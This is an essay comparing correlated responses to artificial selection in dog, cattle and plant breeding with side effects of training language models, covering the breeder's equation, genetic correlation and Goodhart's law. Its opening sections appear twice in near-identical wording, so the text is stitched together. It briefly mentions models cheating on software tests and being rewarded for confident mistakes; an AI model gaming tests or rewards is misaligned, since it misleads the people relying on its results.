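# Correlated effects of selecting for one trait, in breeding and in AI training

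## Breeding, training and the question they share

Artificial selection means choosing which animals or plants will reproduce so that later generations show more of a trait the breeder wants. A trait here is any measurable property, such as milk yield, muzzle length or the number of bristles on a fly. People have bred animals this way for thousands of years and are good at it, but they also tend to get changes they did not choose. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models have a similar problem when training aimed at one behaviour shifts others. Both cases raise the question of how much control the breeder or developer has.

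*English Bulldogs in the UK* (O'Neill, Skipper and colleagues, 2022) traces the breed to a muscular, athletic dog that people set on bulls for sport. After Britain banned the sport in 1835, the bulldog eventually became a show dog. Breed clubs wrote standards describing its ideal appearance, and during the 1890s breeders who followed those standards and show fashions quickly gave it a shorter face, a protruding underjaw, a heavier build and bowed forelegs. Critics at the time complained of noisy breathing, short lives and poor tolerance of heat and exercise.

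The complaints have held up. O'Neill and colleagues compared the 2016 veterinary records of 2,662 English Bulldogs with those of 22,039 other dogs. Vets had diagnosed brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome, in which soft tissue blocks the airways of flat-faced dogs, in 4.2% of the Bulldogs and 0.2% of the rest. After adjustment for age, sex, weight and a few other factors, the Bulldogs had about 19 times the odds of the diagnosis. The 4.2% is probably far too low, since owners often take noisy breathing to be normal for the breed. Ilska, McDonnell and Ladlow (2026), in *Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits*, used results from a standard exercise test instead and found 18.9% of Bulldogs clinically affected, and even that may be an underestimate, because the test is voluntary and the worst cases may stay away. (Not every difference went against the breed.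 Bulldogs had lower odds of six of the 43 disorders in the 2016 comparison, gum disease among them.)

Flat faces and breathing trouble go together because the soft palate, tongue and tonsils did not shrink in proportion when breeders shortened the skull, and they now crowd a smaller space. Packer, Hendricks and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health*, measured 700 dogs of many breeds and then 154 flat-faced ones. The risk of the syndrome rose steeply as the muzzle got shorter, and the syndrome appeared only in dogs whose muzzle was less than half as long as the rest of the head.

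Still, the link between face shape and the breathing disorder is looser than the anatomy might suggest. *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS* (Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 898 dogs from 14 other short-skulled breeds and found that face shape, narrow nostrils and excess weight together accounted for only 20% of the variation in which dogs were affected. King Charles Spaniels, which have very flat faces, breathed better than their face shape would predict. According to Ilska and colleagues, as of May 2026 nobody had published an estimate of how far the same inherited differences influence both face shape and the disorder.

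The show breeders set out to change the shape of the dog's face, and they succeeded. What does that success show about their power to shape the dog as a whole?

Breeders have often rated the power of selection highly, and Charles Darwin collected some of their statements in *On the Origin of Species*. The agricultural writer William Youatt called selection a "magician's wand". Lord Somerville said it was as if sheep breeders had "chalked out upon a wall a form perfect in itself" and then brought it to life. Sir John Sebright, who bred pigeons, said he could produce any given feather in three years but would need six for head and beak. Darwin also warned that anyone who keeps selecting for one peculiarity will almost certainly modify other parts of the body too. He wrote that the breeder does this "unconsciously" in the editions of 1859 and 1860, but used "unintentionally" from 1861 on, as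 the comparison of editions at Darwin Online shows.

Somerville describes someone who draws the whole animal first and then produces it. The bulldog's history supports a much weaker claim. Face shape was the target trait, meaning the one breeders deliberately selected on. Breathing was a side trait, meaning one that mattered but that nobody selected on. We know that face shape changed, but we don't know whether the same breeders could have produced a flat face and easy breathing together if they had wanted both.

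### Heritability and the breeder's equation

Selection can only work with differences that parents pass on. Cows differ in milk yield partly because of their genes and partly because of feed, illness and luck, and a breeder who picks the best milkers picks some lucky cows along with the genetically good ones. Even the genetic part does not all carry over. A calf gets one copy of each gene from each parent, so any advantage that depended on a particular combination of genes in the mother may break up. Geneticists use the term additive genetic variance, written V_A, for the part of the variation that parents do pass on predictably. Dividing it by the total variation in the trait, V_P, gives the heritability:

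h² = V_A / V_P

The term "heritability" goes back to the 1930s, when, according to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, it measured how strongly traits like milk yield and seed production responded to selective breeding. A heritability of 0.3 means that additive genetic differences account for 30% of the variance in a trait among the animals in one population, in one range of conditions, not that genes make 30% of each animal. The environment can still change a highly heritable trait. The heritability of human height is about 0.8, yet average height rose a great deal in many countries over the last century and a half, most likely through better food and medicine.

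Heritability matters to breeders because it tells them how much of their effort will survive into the next generation. The relation is the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population before selection. R, the response, is the change in the population's average one generation later. If offspring inherit, on average, a fraction h² of their parents' distance from the population mean, then parents who average S above the mean will have offspring who average h²S above it, so R = h²S.

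The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives an example in which a population averages 30 on a trait with a heritability of 0.3. The breeder picks five parents scoring 45, 40, 35, 33 and 32. Their average is 37, so S = 7, the expected response is R = 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, and the next generation should average 32.1. But suppose the most extreme parents are also the least fertile, and the five leave 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5 offspring respectively. Weighting each parent by its number of offspring lowers the average to 34.7, S to 4.7 and the expected response to 1.41. The breeder chose the same five parents in both cases, but natural selection, acting through fertility, reduced the expected gain by about a third.

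The equation requires a nearly linear relation between parents and offspring, and an average that isn't drifting for other reasons. If the breeder selects only mothers, as with milk, the response is half as large, according to the lecture notes *Quant. Gen. IV*. Over many generations the prediction gets worse, because selection changes the gene frequencies that V_A depends on.

Bulldogs and their relatives illustrate both terms of the equation. Ilska and colleagues estimated the heritability of the breathing grade, which runs from 0 (clear) to 3 (severe), at 0.21 in Bulldogs, 0.28 in Pugs and 0.45 in French Bulldogs. Breathing can therefore respond to selection, but S has been small. Among tested French Bulldogs, those that went on to breed averaged a grade of 0.60 and the others 0.89. Slightly more than half of them bred, so the parents were about 0.14 of a grade better than the tested dogs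 as a whole. Multiplying that by the heritability of 0.45 gives an expected gain of roughly 0.06 of a grade per generation. This figure is rough, because Ilska and colleagues estimated heritability on a transformed scale, and optimistic, because only 4.3% of French Bulldog litters in the first half of 2025 had two tested parents.

Muzzle length is in the opposite position. Selection has made several of the gene variants behind the short skull nearly universal in the most extreme breeds, so individuals within a breed differ little in face shape. A Pug breeder who wanted to bring back a longer muzzle would have little inherited variation to work with unless they crossed in another breed.

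None of this requires knowing what any gene does. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, describes much of the field as working "unashamedly" at the level of a black box. At the time, geneticists had located almost 50 gene regions affecting human height, but together these explained only about 5% of its genetic variation. Meanwhile, dairy breeders had achieved large genetic gains in the milk yield of American Holstein cows, using statistical models whose assumptions Hill calls biologically unrealistic. Hill suggests that if the methods work, that may be enough. It probably is for raising milk yield, but it's less clear that it would be enough for someone who had to produce a cow with a particular full set of traits.

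### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on its parameters, typically billions of numbers that start out more or less random. Training means adjusting these numbers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. With text, the model usually has to predict the next token. A number called the loss measures how badly it did. The standard loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.20 gives a loss of 1.61, a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, and a probability of 1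 gives zero.

To lower the loss, the training program works out, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter went up very slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. The program then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

A toy model with a single parameter w shows the arithmetic. Let the loss be (w − 3)², and start at w = 1, where the loss is 4 and the slope is −4. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and the loss drops to 2.56. Real training repeats such steps a huge number of times, on all the parameters at once. Although training involves no population or reproduction, developers are in a position somewhat like the breeder's. They choose the examples, the measure of success and the size of the steps, but not what each parameter will end up doing.

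The second stage, post-training, adapts the base model to its intended use. One method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as medical images or well-written answers to questions. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward can come from human judgements of which answers are better, often through a second model trained to predict those judgements. For mathematics and computer code, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

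Both kinds of post-training change a model that already has many abilities, mostly by changing parameters that all those abilities share. A step that improves answers in the training set may therefore also change answers to questions outside it. The loss or reward reflects such a change only if the training data happen to test for it.

### Narrow targets and rich goals

Alignment, in AI research, means getting a system to act on the aims and values that people intend it to have. It differs from capability, because a model may be very good at writing software and still cheat on the tests for that software. Researchers disagree about whose intentions should count and how much of a system's inner workings the word should cover, but nearly every definition includes many properties. People want a model that answers correctly, admits what it doesn't know, refuses to help with serious crimes without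 refusing harmless requests, and behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is checking.

I'll call a goal like that a rich goal, and a single score, such as the percentage of maths problems solved, a narrow target.

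## Breeding, training and the question they share

In artificial selection, breeders choose which animals or plants reproduce so that later generations show more of a desired trait. A trait is any measurable property, such as milk yield, muzzle length or the number of bristles on a fly. People have bred animals this way for thousands of years and are good at it, but they also tend to get changes they did not choose. Similarly, training an artificial intelligence (AI) model for one behaviour can shift others. Both cases raise the question of how much control the breeder or developer has.

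*English Bulldogs in the UK* (O'Neill, Skipper and colleagues, 2022) traces the breed to a muscular, athletic dog that people set on bulls for sport. Britain banned the sport in 1835, and fanciers began showing the dog late in the century. Breed clubs wrote standards for its ideal appearance. During the 1890s, breeders who followed those standards and the fashions of the show ring quickly gave it a shorter face, a protruding underjaw, a heavier build and bowed forelegs. Critics were already complaining of noisy breathing, short lives and poor tolerance of heat and exercise.

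The complaints have held up. O’Neill and colleagues compared the 2016 veterinary records of 2,662 English Bulldogs with those of 22,039 other dogs. Vets had diagnosed brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome, in which soft tissue blocks the airways of flat-faced dogs, in 4.2% of the Bulldogs and 0.2% of the rest. After adjustment for age, sex, weight and a few other factors, the Bulldogs had about 19 times the odds of the diagnosis. The 4.2% is probably far too low, since owners often take noisy breathing to be normal for the breed. Ilska, McDonnell and Ladlow (2026), in *Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits*, used results from a standard exercise test instead and found the disorder in 18.9% of Bulldogs. Even that may be an underestimate, because the test is voluntary and owners of the worst cases may stay away. (Not every difference went against the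 breed. Bulldogs had lower odds of six of the 43 disorders in the 2016 comparison, gum disease among them.)

Breeding dogs for a shorter skull can impair their breathing because the soft palate, tongue and tonsils do not shrink in proportion, so the same tissue crowds a smaller space. Packer, Hendricks and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health*, measured 700 dogs of many breeds and then 154 flat-faced ones. The risk of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome rose steeply as the muzzle got shorter, and it appeared only in dogs whose muzzle was less than half as long as the rest of the head.

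Still, the link between face shape and the breathing disorder is weaker than the anatomy might suggest. *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS* (Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 898 dogs from 14 other short-skulled breeds. Face shape, narrow nostrils and excess weight together accounted for only 20% of the variation in which dogs had the disorder. King Charles Spaniels breathed better than expected for dogs with such flat faces. Ilska and colleagues reported that, as of May 2026, nobody had published an estimate of how far the same inherited differences influence both face shape and the disorder.

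The show breeders set out to change the dog's face and succeeded. What does that show about their power to shape the dog as a whole?

Breeders have often thought selection very powerful. Charles Darwin collected some of their statements in *On the Origin of Species*. The agricultural writer William Youatt called selection a "magician's wand". Lord Somerville said it was as if sheep breeders had "chalked out upon a wall a form perfect in itself" and then brought it to life. Sir John Sebright, who bred pigeons, said he could produce any given feather in three years but would need six for head and beak. Darwin cautioned that anyone who keeps selecting for one peculiarity will almost certainly modify other parts of the body too. Darwin Online's comparison of the editions shows that in 1859 and 1860 he wrote that breeders do this "unconsciously", and that from 1861 he used "unintentionally" instead.

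Somerville describes a breeder who draws the whole animal first and then produces it. The bulldog's history supports a much weaker claim, that breeders can change the trait they select for. Show breeders deliberately selected for face shape, the target trait, and it certainly changed. Breathing was a side trait, meaning one that mattered but that they were not selecting for. Nobody knows what the same breeders could have achieved if they had wanted both a flat face and easy breathing.

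### Heritability and the breeder's equation

Selection can only work with differences that parents pass on. Cows differ in milk yield partly because of their genes and partly because of feed, illness and luck, and a breeder who picks the best milkers picks some lucky cows along with the genetically good ones. Even the genetic part does not all carry over. A calf gets one copy of each gene from each parent, so any advantage that depended on a particular combination of genes in the mother may break up. Geneticists use the term additive genetic variance, written V_A, for the part of the variation that parents do pass on predictably. Dividing it by the total variation in the trait, V_P, gives the heritability:

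h² = V_A / V_P

The term "heritability" goes back to the 1930s, when, according to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, it measured how sensitive traits like milk yield and seed production were to selective breeding. A heritability of 0.3 means that 30% of the variance among the animals in one population, in one range of conditions, comes from additive genetic differences, not that genes make 30% of each animal. The environment can still change a highly heritable trait. The heritability of human height is about 0.8, yet average height has risen a great deal in many countries since the mid-nineteenth century, most likely because of better food and medicine.

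Breeders care about heritability because it determines how much of their effort survives into the next generation. The relation is the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the mean of the chosen parents minus the mean of the whole population before selection. R, the response, is the change in the population mean one generation later. If offspring inherit, on average, a fraction h² of their parents' distance from the population mean, then parents who average S above the mean will have offspring who average h²S above it, so R = h²S.

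The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives an example in which a population averages 30 on a trait with heritability 0.3. The breeder picks five parents scoring 45, 40, 35, 33 and 32. Their average is 37, so S = 7 and R = 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, and the next generation should average 32.1. But suppose the highest-scoring parents are also the least fertile, and the five leave 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5 offspring respectively. Weighting each parent by its number of offspring lowers the average to 34.7 and S to 4.7. The expected response falls to 1.41, a third less than before, even though the breeder chose the same five parents.

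The equation assumes that the relation between parents and offspring is close to a straight line and that the average is not drifting for other reasons. If the breeder selects only mothers, as can happen with milk, the response is half as large, according to the lecture notes *Quant. Gen. IV*. Over many generations the prediction gets worse, because selection changes the gene frequencies on which V_A depends.

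Bulldogs and their relatives illustrate both terms of the equation. Ilska and colleagues estimated the heritability of the breathing grade, which runs from 0 (clear) to 3 (severe), at 0.21 in Bulldogs, 0.28 in Pugs and 0.45 in French Bulldogs. So breathing can respond to selection, but S has been small. Among tested French Bulldogs, those that went on to breed averaged a grade of 0.60 and the others 0.89. Slightly more than half of the tested dogs bred, so the parents averaged about 0.14 of a grade better than the tested dogs as a whole. Multiplying that difference by the heritability of 0.45 gives an expected gain of roughly 0.06 of a grade per generation. This figure is rough because the heritability estimate belongs to a transformed version of the scale, and optimistic because only 4.3% of French Bulldog litters in the first half of 2025 had two tested parents.

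For muzzle length, the shortage is in V_A. Several of the gene variants behind the short skull are now nearly universal in the most extreme breeds, so individuals within a breed differ little in face shape. A Pug breeder who wanted to bring back a longer muzzle would have little inherited variation to work with, however strongly they selected, unless they crossed in another breed. The loss of variation also extends beyond the face. *A genetic assessment of the English bulldog* found large stretches of DNA that are essentially identical across the breed, the result of a small number of founders and intense selection for particular physical traits.

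None of these predictions requires knowing what any gene does. In *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, Hill (2010) describes much of the field as working "unashamedly" at the level of a black box. At the time, geneticists had located almost 50 gene regions affecting human height, which together explained only about 5% of its genetic variation. Meanwhile, dairy breeders had achieved large genetic gains in the milk yield of American Holstein cows using a model of inheritance that Hill calls biologically unrealistic. Hill suggests that if the methods work, perhaps that is enough. It probably is for raising milk yield, but it's less clear that it would be for a breeder who had promised a cow with a particular full set of traits.

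### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on its parameters, typically billions of numbers. These start out more or less random, and training adjusts them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. With text, the model usually has to predict the next token, and a number called the loss measures how badly it did. The standard loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.20 gives a loss of 1.61, 0.25 gives 1.39, and 1 gives zero.

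To lower the loss, the training program works out, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter went up very slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. The program then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

A toy model with a single parameter w shows the arithmetic. The loss is (w − 3)², and w starts at 1, where the loss is 4 and the slope is −4. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and the loss drops to 2.56. Real training repeats such steps a huge number of times, on all the parameters at once. Developers are in a position somewhat like the breeder's, although training involves no population and no reproduction. They choose the examples, the measure of success and the size of the steps, but not what each parameter will end up doing.

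The second stage, post-training, adapts the base model to its intended use. One method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as medical images or good answers to questions. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score, called the reward, can come from human judgements of which answers are better, often through a second model that has learned to predict those judgements. For mathematics and computer code, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

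Post-training changes parameters that many of a model's existing abilities share. A training step that improves answers in the training set may therefore also change answers to questions outside it. The loss or reward will reflect such a change only if the training data happen to test for it.

### Narrow targets and rich goals

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to act on the aims and values people intend it to have. It differs from capability, because a model may be very good at writing software and still cheat on the tests for it. Researchers disagree about whose intentions should count, but nearly every version of alignment involves many properties. People want a model that answers correctly, admits what it doesn't know, refuses to help with serious crimes without refusing harmless requests, and behaves the same way when nobody is checking. This goal is much broader than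 a target such as the percentage of maths problems solved.

A target can be broad even when it is a single number. Breeders can combine several traits into an index, with a weight for each, and select on the total. A human rater's score for an answer likewise combines many considerations. How narrow the target is depends on which properties the number leaves out or measures badly. For example, a rater who cannot tell a confident mistake from a correct answer will reward both.

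Stating a property as part of the goal doesn't help much either, unless selection acts on it. The British standard for the French Bulldog has included "well-opened nostrils" since the early 1990s, but Ilska and colleagues found open nostrils in only 6.2% of the French Bulldogs they had records for. This is partly because few breeders of these dogs are held to the standard. About 95% of the recent population had no show winner among their parents or grandparents. Similarly, a developer's written description of good behaviour does little to shape a model until it affects the data, the loss or the reward.

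This suggests a distinction between pushing a trait, which means raising or lowering it and accepting whatever else happens, and steering, which loosely means getting both the target and the side traits where one wants them. For example, a dog may or may not have a flat face, and may or may not breathe easily, which makes four combinations. The show breeders started with an athletic, longer-faced dog and ended with a flat-faced one that often struggled for air, so their record covers one change, from one of these combinations to another.

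The combination they missed, a flat face with easy breathing, does exist in individual dogs. About 81% of the tested Bulldogs were free of clinically significant disease, though the caveat about volunteers applies, and the King Charles Spaniels did better than expected. But finding such dogs does not mean breeders can bring a whole breed to that point and keep it there. The very flattest faces may also limit how well the average dog can breathe.

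A developer whose fine-tuning reliably raises a model's maths score has shown, as the show breeders did, that the trait can be changed. This is useful evidence, because developers can't steer a trait they can't change. But repeating the result wouldn't show whether the developer could have raised the score while also making the model more candid about its mistakes.

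## How selection on one trait moves another

When a breeder picks parents for one trait, those parents usually differ from the rest of the population in other traits too. The offspring inherit some of these differences but not others. If selection on the target trait causes a heritable change in another trait, geneticists call that change a correlated response. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, wrote that selecting on one character "almost always leads to changes in others".

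Predicting these changes requires breeding values. An animal's breeding value for a trait is the sum of the average effects of the genes it carries, expressed as a difference from the population mean. An offspring's breeding value is, on average, the mean of its parents' breeding values. The additive genetic variance, V_A, is the variance of breeding values across the population.

Suppose a breeder selects only on a target trait x, and the chosen parents average S_x above the population mean. By the breeder's equation, their mean breeding value for x exceeds the population's by R_x = h_x²S_x.

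Now take a side trait y, and plot every animal's breeding value for y against its breeding value for x. If animals with high values for one tend to have high values for the other, the best-fitting straight line slopes upward. Its slope is

b = Cov(A_x, A_y) / V_A(x)

where Cov(A_x, A_y) is the genetic covariance, a measure of how far the two breeding values vary together. Parents who average R_x above the mean in breeding value for x will average b × R_x above it for y, or below it if the slope is negative. Their offspring inherit that difference, so the correlated response is

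CR_y = b × R_x

Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, rearranges this into its classical form:

CR_y = i × h_x × h_y × r_A × σ_P(y)

Here i is the selection intensity (S_x divided by the standard deviation of x), h_x and h_y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σ_P(y) is the standard deviation of y in the population. The genetic correlation, r_A, is the genetic covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The direct response is R_x = i × h_x² × σ_P(x), so the product h_x h_y r_A plays the same role for the side trait as the heritability, h_x², does for the target.

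The side trait therefore moves further when the breeder selects harder, when both traits are more heritable, and when the genetic correlation, r_A, is further from zero. The direction it moves depends only on the sign of r_A. We don't have a value of r_A for face shape and breathing in flat-faced dogs.

### Genetic and phenotypic correlation

Breeders can directly measure the phenotypic correlation, which is the correlation between two traits as they appear in a herd or a field. It reflects both inherited and environmental causes. For example, well-fed cows may be heavier and produce more milk, even if different genes affect the two traits.

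Walsh gives an example of how parents' values for an unselected trait can mislead. Trait x has a heritability of 0.5 and trait y a heritability of 0.3. The breeder selects on x and picks parents who average 10 units above the mean, so x should rise by 5. Because the two traits have a phenotypic correlation of 0.5, these parents also average 5 units above the mean for y. The change in y depends on the genetic correlation, so it's wrong to apply the breeder's equation again and predict a rise of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. If both traits vary equally, selecting parents with these same averages will raise y by about 1.9 when the genetic correlation is 0.5, leave it unchanged when the correlation is zero, and lower it by about 0.8 when the correlation is −0.2.

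The phenotypic and genetic correlations between two traits can differ widely. In *Rapid reversal of a potentially constraining genetic covariance*, Steven, Anderson and colleagues (2019) studied male white campions, a flowering plant in which males with more flowers tend to have thinner leaves. In their starting population, the phenotypic correlation between flower number and leaf thinness was only 0.08, but they estimated the genetic correlation at 0.64. A grower who judged by the plants' appearance would have expected selection for more flowers to barely change leaf thickness.

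To estimate a genetic correlation, geneticists compare different traits in relatives, such as x in parents and y in their offspring. Relatives share genes, but each has had its own environment, so good soil under one plant doesn't raise both measurements. These estimates need many families and are often imprecise. In the campions, the standard error of the genetic covariance was half the covariance itself.

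### Pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium

Genetic correlations have two main causes. One is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects several traits. A possible case comes from maize and its wild ancestor, teosinte. According to UBC's *Two steps forward -- one step back*, Doebley and colleagues examined two regions of DNA that contribute to the differences between the plants. One region affected all nine of the traits they measured, and the other affected eight. (A region can contain more than one gene, so this is strong evidence of shared inheritance but weaker evidence that any single gene does everything.)

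The other cause is linkage disequilibrium, in which variants of different genes occur together more often than they would by chance. Despite the name, the genes don't have to be close together on a chromosome. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* describes how mate choice can create it. Suppose some genes affect the length of males' tails and others affect how much females like long tails. Females with a strong preference mate with long-tailed males, so their offspring tend to inherit both sets of variants. Selection for longer tails will then also strengthen the preference, even though no gene affects both.

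A correlation due to pleiotropy persists when selection stops, but one due to linkage disequilibrium fades because sexual reproduction reshuffles the variants each generation. If mating is random, the association is multiplied by 1 − c per generation, where c is the chance that the two genes separate when a parent makes an egg or sperm. For genes on different chromosomes, c is one half, so only about 3% of the association remains after five generations. For close neighbours that separate 1% of the time, 95% remains. Linkage disequilibrium can last if something keeps rebuilding it, as the females' preference does. A correlation due to pleiotropy disappears if every animal ends up with the same variant of the gene.

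### Several traits at once

Breeders often select on more than one trait, and natural selection nearly always acts on many. With two traits, each response has a direct part and a part that comes through the other trait:

R₁ = V₁β₁ + Cβ₂

R₂ = Cβ₁ + V₂β₂

V₁ and V₂ are the additive genetic variances of the two traits, and C is their genetic covariance. The betas are selection gradients, which measure direct selection on each trait as the change in relative fitness per unit of that trait, with the other held fixed. In a breeding programme, fitness is the number of offspring the breeder lets an animal have.

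Take V₁ = 4, V₂ = 9 and C = 3, and let the breeder push only the first trait, with β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0. Then

R₁ = 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0 = 2

R₂ = 3 × 0.5 + 9 × 0 = 1.5

The second trait rises by 1.5 although nobody selected on it. The earlier formula gives the same answer, since the slope b is 3/4 and 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The genetic correlation is the genetic covariance divided by the product of the two genetic standard deviations, or 3 / (2 × 3) = 0.5. To keep the second trait unchanged, the breeder would have to select against it at the same time.

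For any number of traits, geneticists put the variances and covariances into a table called the G matrix, with the variances on the diagonal, and write

R = Gβ

*Evolution and Stability of the G-Matrix on a Landscape* (Jones, Arnold and Bürger, 2004) credits this equation to a 1979 paper by the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande. β is a gradient in the same mathematical sense as the gradient of the loss in AI training. In 1983 Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to estimate β in wild populations by multiple regression of fitness on the traits. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) describes the separation of selection from inheritance as a lasting legacy of that work. This separation lets biologists estimate β from trait measurements and survival records, and G independently from data on relatives.

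The selection differential, S, includes differences that come from selection on other traits as well as on the trait itself. The selection gradient, β, leaves out the part of each difference that the other measured traits account for. It is calculated as β = P⁻¹S, where P is the matrix of phenotypic variances and covariances.

LibreTexts reports on 634 medium ground finches, one of the species of Darwin's finches, that researchers measured in 1976. Only 15% survived to 1977. The survivors' bills were 0.54 mm longer than average, but the survivors were also heavier and had deeper bills. Once the researchers accounted for those two traits, the selection gradient for bill length was slightly negative (−0.144), so selection had, if anything, favoured shorter bills. The average bill in the next generation was still longer, 10.95 mm instead of 10.63 mm, because bill length had genetic correlations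 of 0.9 or more with both weight and bill depth.

A trait can also show almost no differential while selection acts on it strongly. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) discusses Lande and Arnold's data on 94 bugs collected beside Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive. The survivors' average thorax size was about the same as the whole sample's, yet the gradient was strongly positive for thorax size and strongly negative for wing size. Bugs with a large thorax tend to have large wings, so selection for smaller wings nearly cancelled the effect of selection for a larger thorax.

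Applying the breeder's equation to each trait separately can give badly wrong predictions when the traits are correlated. Walsh considers a crop whose selected parents averaged 10 units less oil than the population, 10 more protein and 100 more yield. Treating each trait separately predicts changes of −4.5 in oil, +2.7 in protein and +35.3 in yield. The full equation, which accounts for the correlations, predicts −13.6, +12.3 and +65.1. It also shows that selection acted directly to lower protein, even though the selected parents had more protein than average and their offspring are predicted to as well.

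### Correlated responses and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It is easy to confuse with a correlated response, because in both cases someone hits a target and is disappointed with the result. In a correlated response, a trait other than the one selected for changes, whereas under Goodhart's law the measured score diverges from the quality it was meant to measure.

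LibreTexts describes an experiment in which Wilkinson bred stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit on the ends of long stalks. For ten generations, he bred from the 10 males out of 50 with the highest ratio of eye-stalk to body length in two populations, and from the 10 with the lowest ratio in two others. He chose the females at random. By the end, males averaged 1.29 in the lines bred for a high ratio and 1.14 in those bred for a low ratio, while females averaged 0.90 and 0.82. The females changed because many of the same inherited differences affect both sexes. This correlated response involved no Goodhart problem, because Wilkinson selected directly on the trait he meant to change, the ratio in males.

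Goodhart's law can apply without a change in any other trait. Suppose a breeding society ranks cows by their milk yield on one test day each year, and owners start giving them extra feed just beforehand. Recorded yields go up, but yields over the whole year and the cows' breeding values do not. Raters who reward a language model's confident mistakes create a similar gap between its score and its accuracy.

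A Goodhart problem and a correlated response can happen at once. Suppose a pig breeder wants more muscle but selects on live weight, because a scale is cheap, and most of the inherited variation in weight is in fat. Let the additive genetic variance of weight be 4, its genetic covariance with muscle 0.4 and its genetic covariance with fat 3.6. A selection gradient of 0.5 on weight then raises weight by 2 kg, muscle by 0.2 kg and fat by 1.8 kg. Weight has risen ten times as much as the muscle it stood for, which is the Goodhart problem, and the extra fat is a correlated response.

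Selecting on a stand-in isn't always a mistake. If the intensity of selection is the same, the gain in the wanted trait from selecting on the stand-in, relative to selecting on the wanted trait itself, is

r_A × h(stand-in) / h(wanted trait)

If the heritability is 0.64 for the stand-in and 0.16 for the wanted trait, the square roots are 0.8 and 0.4, and selecting on the stand-in works better than selecting on the wanted trait directly whenever the genetic correlation is above 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Walsh points out that a stand-in can also work better if breeders can measure it in both sexes but the wanted trait in only one, since they can then select more intensely. In all these cases the wanted trait changes through a correlated response, so the method depends on the genetic correlation staying high during selection.

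### Why predictions get worse over generations

R = Gβ predicts the response to selection over one generation. Jones and colleagues note that it doesn't require G to be constant, although it is only an approximation unless the traits follow a normal distribution. For forecasts over many generations, geneticists usually have only one estimate of G, so they treat it as constant.

Holsinger recounts Arnold's study of garter snakes in California. Inland snakes had about 16 more body vertebrae and 10 more tail vertebrae than coastal ones. Arnold used the equation in reverse to calculate what selection would have produced the difference. By this calculation, selection on the body accounted for 49% of the difference in the tail. But the figure assumes that G stayed the same throughout the divergence, and that selection rather than chance made the populations diverge.

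*Predicting longterm response to selection* identifies two problems with such forecasts. G, the matrix of genetic variances and covariances, may change. Selection may also change, because natural selection is likely to oppose the breeder's selection, either on the target trait or on traits correlated with it.

G changes partly because selection alters the gene frequencies it depends on. A gene with two variants contributes 2p(1 − p)a² to a trait's additive genetic variance, where p is the frequency of one variant and a is the effect of each copy. It contributes 2p(1 − p)a_x a_y to the genetic covariance of traits x and y. Both contributions are largest when p is one half and are zero when every animal has the same variant.

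An invented case with two genes shows how continued selection can reverse its effect on another trait. Each copy of the first gene's favoured variant adds 2 units to the target trait and 1 to the side trait. Each copy of the second gene's favoured variant adds 1 to the target and subtracts 1 from the side trait. With both variants at a frequency of one half, the covariance is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so selecting for the target raises the side trait. The first variant spreads faster because it adds more to the target. By the time it reaches 95%, the second is at about 81%, and the covariance is roughly 0.19 − 0.31 = −0.12, so further selection for the target lowers the side trait.

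Changes like these may explain why selecting on x and measuring y often gives results inconsistent with selecting on y and measuring x, even though the classical formula uses the same genetic correlation for both. Bohren and colleagues looked for an explanation in how selection changes the genetic covariance.

Sometimes G changes within a few generations. Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) tested R = Gβ in *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, using a three-generation experiment that selected *Brassica rapa* plants for tallness or shortness. Height and most of the 12 scent compounds they measured moved in the predicted direction, though height moved less than predicted. The equation also predicted smaller flowers in the short plants, but those plants grew larger ones. The additive genetic variance of height was about 2.8 cm² in the tall line,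 compared with about 23 cm² in the unselected and short lines.

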